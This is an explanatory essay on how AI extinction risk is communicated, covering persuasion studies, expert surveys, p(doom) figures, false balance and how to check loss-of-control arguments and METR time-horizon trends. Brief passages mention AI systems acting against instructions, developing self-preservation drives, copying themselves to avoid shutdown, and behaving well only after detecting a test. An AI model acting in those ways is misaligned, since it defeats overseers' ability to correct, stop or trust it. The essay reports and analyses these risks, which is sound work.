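Engagious had no control group, and it also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Still, it makes sense that the break-in would persuade people more than a list of names, because outsiders had investigated it, whereas the first script asked the audience to defer to three executives. But a break-in is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone, and people who came to find extinction plausible because of it may have concluded more than the evidence supports.

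Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations from public figures without saying who had written them. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", while 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation. Nobody saw the same quotations with the names attached, so we cannot tell how much difference the names would have made.

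Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI's effects on the environment, a negative one, or no text at all. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's expectations by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for fridges with AI, and that could easily be chance given the number of outcomes.

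However, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists. Neither source had an obvious stake in the answer. So we can learn little from the experiment about how people would respond to a chief executive or a former employee.

*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with a more useful range of sources. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, a government, an AI company, the traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. The dataset includes the raw answers and the design, but not the findings. The experiment also varied the type of risk, which left only about 53 people in each of its 12 groups, so it could easily miss a modest difference between sources.

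### Newcomers and experts at the same talk

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human writing might be better at understanding human goals. The audience asked questions at the end.

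*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a public event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% (midpoint 50%) to 60–80% (midpoint 70%). The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

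| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers and experts started with similar estimates and diverged during the event. The newcomers may have heard good arguments that the experts had already taken into account, or they may have missed flaws in the arguments that the experts noticed. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers.

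There are other reasons for caution. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already very worried. The study had no control group, so some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour listening to a speaker who plainly wanted higher ones. The speaker also helped write up the results, although he and Kestin listed most of these limits.

### Arguments with and without replies

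AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more informal study, with about 570 Americans in four polls. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless. They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

AI Impacts' first poll, of 40 people, showed counterarguments under each argument. Afterward, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. Its main poll, of 500 people, left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts ran these as separate polls rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, and the first sample was very small. But the reversal suggests that some of the increase in other experiments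 may depend on readers hearing only one side.

Lower estimates after reading both sides may be reasonable, since people should move towards good counterarguments. But if the counterarguments are bad, people may be reacting to the mere presence of an objection, as one reader of the results suggested. To find out which it was, AI Impacts would have needed to test both strong and weak counterarguments.

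It did include one deliberately irrelevant argument, which had the same introduction as the others but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. This argument was among the three worst at raising estimates of the risk of catastrophe, yet among the three rated most compelling. Perhaps people rated it highly because the claim about music was believable. In any case, ratings of how compelling a message is seem to be a poor guide to whether it supports its conclusion.

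The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk, possibly because some participants deferred to the experts. As another comment pointed out, the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, while participants' average estimate before reading anything was 24%. A participant with that estimate who deferred to the experts would have lowered it.

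### What counted as success

Almost all these studies measured concern, perceived risk or support for a policy. Those measures are enough for researchers who only want to know how people react to a message, but many people who use the results treat more concern as the aim. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. Wilson took this as evidence that brief educational material works, but misleading material could have produced the same figure.

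It also isn't obvious that the public lacks concern about AI. In a recent Pew survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

Hou and colleagues quizzed participants on the articles they had read and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. They did not examine whether participants who understood the articles better reacted differently.

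None of the studies measured calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Kestin and Soares found that the share of people who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but a newcomer who hears one articulate speaker may feel the same clarity even when the speaker is wrong.

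Brodeur and colleagues found the reverse. People who read one short text about AI and the environment rated themselves less informed than the control group did, by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Perhaps the text made them realise how little they had known, which would be useful to learn. Neither study included questions with known answers, so neither can show whose confidence was justified.

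Experiments on AI chatbots come closer to measuring judgement, because some of them use false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a short warning beforehand helped participants resist a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. This resistance would be a drawback if it extended to good arguments.

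### Choosing messages by their power to mobilise

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked that theme fourth of six.

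This method can only rank messages. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 moved people to act or none did, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not record whether anyone signed or wrote anything. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a reason to doubt that the top-ranked theme would mobilise people. In the climate megastudies, messages that changed attitudes often failed to change behaviour.

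Trippenbach and colleagues also argue on democratic grounds for starting with the effects of AI that people already care about, as campaigners on civil rights and climate change have done. Most people say they want AI regulated, but they rank it well below problems such as war and unemployment. When few voters care much about an issue, politicians can safely leave it to officials and lobbyists, and the technology industry has plenty of lobbyists. On this view, a careful account of extinction gives the public no influence if nobody reads it.

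People cannot hold a government to account on an issue they never think about, and a campaign can get their attention without misleading anyone. A parent who learns of a real danger posed by chatbots benefits from knowing about it, whatever the campaigner's reasons for mentioning it.

The objection is that choosing a message by what it makes people do treats them as a means to the campaigner's end. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They still recommend vivid stories of this kind to make the issue seem more important, "regardless of how common they may be". They also hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that reduce AI risks more broadly, including catastrophic ones. Someone who signs a petition to protect jobs may not want those rules or know that the campaigners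 want them.

Engagious planned a similar script, which would begin with current problems, "harness that credibility" to introduce catastrophic risks, and end with regulation. But its first round had already found that participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the section on catastrophic risks may have been unnecessary for winning that support. If the script was meant to convince people about those risks, that section needed its own evidence.

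Selecting messages by their effects can also favour false ones. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranks the topics of more than 1,000 videos by how much they increased support for the Democratic Party. Its example of a successful approach opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, replies that the figure has no credible basis and calls the exercise "optimizing disinformation". ITIF has its own position to defend and also attacks the poll as anti-business, but its point about the method is sound. If a team tests hundreds of scripts and keeps the most persuasive ones without checking whether they are true, exaggerated scripts are more likely to be chosen.

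Campaigners can avoid much of this problem by using audience research to choose the subject and evidence to decide what to say about it. If people care most about jobs, a campaigner can give a realistic range of forecasts about jobs and admit that economists disagree. Campaigners can also ask whether a message would still work if the audience knew how and why it was chosen. An honest explanation of job losses probably would, unlike a story picked because it makes a rare event seem common, which would probably fail.

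### A trial that would measure better judgement

A better trial would measure whether people can tell good arguments about AI from bad ones after reading a message. Researchers could write pairs of short arguments, one sound and one flawed, with half the pairs warning about AI and half reassuring. One flawed warning might be that a model has a two-hour time horizon, so it can replace a worker for two hours. A flawed reassurance might be that a model must be safe because it behaved well in a test, even though it had detected the test. To keep their own opinions out of the scoring, the researchers should use only errors that both worried and sceptical experts recognise.

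They would then randomly assign people to read one of several texts and ask everyone to rate the credibility of the same arguments from 0 to 100. The results below are invented to show how the scoring would work.

| What people read first | Sound warning | Flawed warning | Sound reassurance | Flawed reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| One-sided warning | 70 | 65 | 40 | 35 |
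| Advice to doubt everything | 40 | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| Balanced explanation | 65 | 40 | 65 | 40 |

The one-sided warning made warnings 15 points more credible, so it would rank first by the measures used in most existing experiments. But its readers rated sound arguments only 5 points above flawed ones, the same gap as among people who had read about something unrelated. The advice to doubt everything did no better. The balanced explanation increased the gap from 5 points to 25. It left the average credibility of warnings unchanged at 52.5, so a study that measured only concern might have found no benefit.

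If this gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across people, the trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement. Four groups would need about 1,600 people, fewer than Brodeur and colleagues recruited.

To measure calibration, the researchers could ask factual questions, such as what a published safety test found, and ask people how sure they are of each answer. If people are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of will be right. This would show whether a message made people more confident without making them more accurate. This method could not score their estimates of how likely extinction is, because nobody knows the right answer.

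Deliberative polls offer a model for the balanced text. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that in these polls, a random sample of citizens reads vetted materials, discusses them in small groups and questions competing experts. Surveys before and after have often found that participants know more by the end. Researchers testing short messages could vet their materials in the same way without holding the meetings. Because participants would read flawed arguments, the researchers should also explain the flaws afterwards and check that people understood, much as researchers in the conspiracy experiments measured belief again after debriefing.

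Finally, the researchers should repeat the test some weeks later, in a setting where people are free to ignore the message. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, argues that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade, because people in everyday life don't have to finish the conversation. Experiments probably overstate the effect of a balanced explanation of AI risk for the same reason. The explanation may improve the judgement of everyone who reads it, but most people may read a frightening headline instead.

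## What can be said honestly when AI experts disagree?

Climate communicators can say that 97% of climate scientists agree because those scientists have reached the same conclusion about something that is already happening. AI researchers are estimating the probability of a future catastrophe, and their estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at the extremes: Yann LeCun, who considers the risk effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

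### What people agreed to when they signed the 2023 statement

The closest thing to a consensus message about AI is a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

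Anyone who signed the statement was asserting that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it should be a global priority. They were not asserting how likely extinction is, when or how it might happen, or what governments should do, so a researcher who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign. The press release's headline went further than this, describing a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the statement compares only priorities and not the size of the risks.

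The sentence was short on purpose. According to its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. It suited that purpose because it showed that prominent scientists shared the worry, but it is poor evidence of how large they think the risk is.

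Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience whether they agreed with the same sentence. Before the talk, 93% did, but only 57% put the chance of catastrophe at 40% or higher, so at least 36% agreed with the sentence while giving a lower estimate. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% also agreed with it.

Some writers still treat the statement as a measure of consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says there is a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, and cites the statement and a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave a lower chance. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, which is worth reporting, but it doesn't show that they agree the danger is large.

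*Pacing the Frontier*, a newer statement published in July 2026, makes a more specific request. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their reasons varied. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, while Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her. A journalist can accurately report that these employees made this request, but it would be wrong to report that 1,171 experts expect a disaster. The journalist should also mention that the employees' opinions may not be independent.

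### How one survey produced several headlines

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but people still quote them, often without saying which question they come from.

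Each researcher saw at most one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

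The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. A few very high answers can pull the mean far above the median. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, although four of the five answered 10% or less. Someone can therefore quote the mean to alarm people or the median to calm them. A third option is to report that between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. All three are true, so an honest account should give at least two of them.

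The answers also depended on the wording. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave higher estimates, perhaps because a specific danger is easier to imagine. The wording made an even bigger difference to forecasts of progress. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

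Only 15% of the invited researchers took part in the survey. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views on AI risk. They found no sign of a large bias, but the views of the other 85% are unknown. They also point out that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

### What newer surveys and panels found

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control or switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

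The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Field concluded that better communication should begin with these ideas, a version of the deficit model applied to experts. That conclusion may be right, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered questions over several rounds. Their typical ratings of how much harm various risks would cause clustered around "substantial". They disagreed most sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, and there is no historical record of such outcomes to calibrate a guess. They also disagreed about responsibility, such as whether companies that supply computing infrastructure should answer for what AI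 agents do with it. More data would not settle that question, because it depends on values.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a reader who could identify the best expert would therefore not get a confident answer. Most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

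The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert on its panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore be about how fast AI will progress. The panel answered the questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before AI companies disclosed the July break-ins.

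The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 70%. Members of the public were less worried than the experts on this question and gave 35%.

Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys used different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a change.

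### Why sceptics and worried experts stay apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* tested whether the two sides disagree because they have not listened to each other. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

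At the start of the debate, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the worried group put it at 25%. By the end, the estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates said growing attention from policymakers had persuaded them, not the debate. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

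Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group thought about how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

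One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while years of progress without one would make the other participants less worried. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point.

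The project was small, and its organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the figures do not represent experts in general. The groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years.

### What admitting disagreement does to trust

There is little evidence that people will stop listening if they hear that the experts are divided. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared messages with and without stated uncertainty, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The result held for the seven studies without major flaws in their methods. However, most of the studies used fictitious situations, so they are weaker evidence of how people respond to a real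 company they already distrust.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) reviewed 43 articles and examined expert disagreement separately from other kinds of uncertainty. Telling people about disagreement made their attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.12) but did not affect credibility. At that effect size, the average person who heard about the disagreement would be less favourable than about 55% of those who did not. This shift is small and arguably appropriate, because people should be less confident in a claim that experts dispute.

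How people learn of the disagreement may matter. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on a disputed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People found experts less credible when half asserted the link and half denied it than when all agreed that the matter was uncertain. A joint statement by a worried researcher and a sceptic, setting out where they differ, might therefore leave both more credible than a televised argument would. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI.

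How admitting uncertainty affects trust also depends on what the audience already believes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, ran experiments on vaccines and extreme weather with about 1,600 people in total. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence fitted people's beliefs and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. If the same is true of AI, a campaigner who admits doubts will gain trust among sceptics but lose some among supporters. A campaigner who tests messages only on supporters would see only the loss.

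Giving a numerical range seems to damage trust less than describing uncertainty vaguely. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people an estimate of a quantity such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a minimum and a maximum, and others read only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The vague wording clearly reduced trust in the number, but the range did not. These estimates were about the present or past, though, so a range of opinions about the future may affect trust differently.

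In the vaccine experiments, people also reacted less strongly to worsening news when they had been told early about the uncertainty. But Batteux and colleagues caution that giving only a range can increase worry and reduce understanding, so a communicator should also explain where the uncertainty comes from.

### Should the public hear a probability of doom?

AI researchers call a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". The term was once mostly an insiders' joke, but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported growing interest in it after the warnings of September 2026.

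Critics object that no method supports such numbers. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about one in ten such days, but nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction that way. Grace and colleagues, who collect these estimates, concede that there are "no established methods" of making such judgements well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that questions due to resolve by 2030 should help show whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. Even then, skill at medium-term forecasts may not carry over to forecasts that run to the end of the century.

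Defenders of the numbers reply that words hide disagreement. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people differ considerably in what they take "likely" or "unlikely" to mean. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one sceptic considered even a 1% risk high. That sceptic and a worried participant could both have told a journalist that the risk was "high", without readers learning that the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

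A probability of doom is a report of what somebody thinks, so the critics are right that it doesn't measure the risk. It is still useful alongside other people's estimates because, as the defenders say, the numbers reveal disagreement. An estimate is misleading by itself, especially if the reader doesn't know what outcome it refers to, and the best-known estimates refer to quite different outcomes. Two in the table below come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* describes.

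| Source | Outcome | Median estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Digital Watch | Extinction by 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 project | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Worried group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

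News reports often leave out such details. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, for example, was for the next ten years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the ten years in its headline, but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* did not. Specialists make similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented one result as an ordinary probability, although the question had asked people to predict others' answers. The institute later corrected this, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

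Asking a chatbot does not resolve the disagreement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace's question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence, though someone who consulted three chatbots might conclude from it that the matter was nearly settled.

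### Rewriting a vague warning

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported. A reader cannot tell from these words whether "meaningful" is 1% or 40%, whether "very near" is months or years, or whether other experts agree. A journalist could not supply Christiano's number for him, but could write something like this:

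> Paul Christiano thinks people could soon lose control of AI for good. Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. In a survey that closed in June, the typical expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if it advances rapidly, and less than 0.1% if it advances slowly. By 2100, those chances rise to 10% and 2%. Some experts give much higher or much lower figures, and all of them are judgements rather than measurements. Experts also differ over how soon AI will far surpass people, whether it will develop dangerous goals, and whether society will respond in time. Many sceptics would worry more if tests showed that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and many worried experts would worry less if AI improved for years without becoming able to do so.

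This rewrite is much longer than the original, and few headlines have room for it. An editor who had to cut it could drop the figures for 2100 but should keep the disagreement and the reasons for it. Another weakness is that the panel forecast deaths, but people might permanently lose control of AI by 2030 without anyone dying by then. The panel's low figures for 2030 therefore don't refute Christiano. A careful journalist would ask him for his own estimate and what he meant by "loss of control".

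### The opposite mistake

Journalists can also exaggerate disagreement through false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally well supported when they are not. The usual example is a television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that humans are warming the planet, which makes a 97% consensus look like an even split.

A debate about AI between someone certain of doom and someone who dismisses the risk would mislead viewers, because most researchers hold neither view. In the 2023 survey, about 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, but only one in ten put it at 25% or more, so roughly half were between those figures. A producer could invite someone from that middle group instead, or at least tell viewers how common each guest's opinion is among researchers.

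Disagreement about one claim can also create false balance about another. Experts are divided over extinction, but not over everything. In the same survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and 86% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. A company that responds to evidence of fraud or dangerous chatbot advice by saying "experts disagree about AI risk" is using a real dispute about the future to cast doubt on harms that have already happened. The CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism misled readers in a similar way.

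## What would make an AI risk argument checkable?

Experts who disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe may still agree about much of the evidence. A non-specialist can therefore often learn more by taking an argument apart than by choosing an expert to believe about its conclusion. Some of the parts are much easier to check than others. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the argument into separate claims, and add any claim it needs but leaves out.
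2. Decide what kind of claim each one is, such as a recorded event, a test result, a trend or a forecast.
3. Before looking at the evidence, name a result that would count against the claim.
4. Work out who could get that result. It might be anyone with a calculator, a programmer with public data, an evaluator with access to a company's systems, or only the company.
5. Write down what still rests on trust, and whose word it is.

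An AI risk argument is easier to check when the people making it say in advance what result would count against it. If they decide afterwards, they can treat a model that misbehaves as proof of danger, and a model that behaves well as proof that it can hide the danger.

### Taking apart the argument for loss of control

A common argument about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop AI systems, has three premises: AI systems are growing more capable, they sometimes act against instructions, and developers cannot reliably prevent this. Its conclusion is that a catastrophe is possible.

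| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it | Who can test it | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems are growing more capable | Trend | New models stop improving on tasks written before they were built | Evaluators can run the tasks, and anyone can check the arithmetic | That the tasks resemble real work and developers did not train on them |
| They sometimes act against instructions | Recorded events and tests | The supposed victim finds no trace of the event, or records show that someone ordered it | The organisations affected, and investigators with access to the records | That the records are complete |
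| Developers cannot reliably prevent this | Judgement about current methods | Outside testers try hard for months and cannot make it happen | Evaluators with access to the systems that companies use internally | That companies show them those systems and report failures |
| It will continue in systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe (usually unstated) | Forecast | Misbehaviour becomes steadily rarer as systems improve | Evaluators can follow the trend, but nobody can test systems that do not exist | That the trend will hold |
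| A catastrophe is therefore possible | Conclusion | One of the claims above fails | Anyone can check whether the conclusion follows | Judgement about events without precedent |

The conclusion follows only if misbehaviour continues in much more powerful systems, and the usual version of the argument leaves that claim out. Veiga notes that the International AI Safety Report found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. So today's systems may misbehave without being able to cause a catastrophe, and later systems that could cause one may behave better.

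Hardly any evidence could count against a claim that something is "possible", so a listener should ask how likely the speaker thinks each step of the argument is. Suppose the speaker gives each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. People who find every step convincing may be surprised that the whole chain is less likely than not. But this method can also make a risk look too small, because almost anything looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps, and a catastrophe might happen by another route.

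### Checking the arithmetic of a trend

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours, up from about 1 hour in March 2025. Readers can check with a calculator whether these figures are consistent.

Doubling 1 hour four times gives 16 hours, and five times gives 32, so reaching 27 hours takes slightly less than five doublings (4.75, the base-2 logarithm of 27). March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months, so the doubling time is 20 divided by 4.75, or 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from a start of 1 hour, it would have reached 47 hours by November 2026.

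The two figures can differ for several innocent reasons. The calculation uses only two points, whereas METR fits a line through many models, and the slope of that line depends on where it starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.4 months) for models since 2019, 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models since 2024. METR also plots models by their release dates, and a small change in dates changes the result. If 18 months had passed instead of 20, the calculation would give 3.8 months.

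METR also changed the tasks. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because horizon estimates fell for old models (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and rose for some newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5). The November figure of 27 hours comes from still newer and harder tasks, so it may not be comparable with the 1 hour from March 2025. The two doubling times would agree exactly if the model from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 34 minutes on the new tasks, which is within the range of 32 to 106 minutes that METR had already given for that model.

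The mismatch is not a sign of a serious mistake, though a result of 12 months would have been. But this check can only catch figures that contradict each other. Both figures came from METR, so an error that affected them equally would go unnoticed.

A more skilled reader can look for errors of that kind in how METR calculates a horizon. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model has a 50% chance on a 27-hour task, 75% on a 9-hour task and 25% on an 81-hour task.

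Real models do not follow this curve exactly because they sometimes fail very easy tasks. In a note on its assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Such a model would be strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent estimates by up to a quarter.

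The measurement is weakest on long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take at least 8 hours, and used estimates for the rest. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it needed new tasks.

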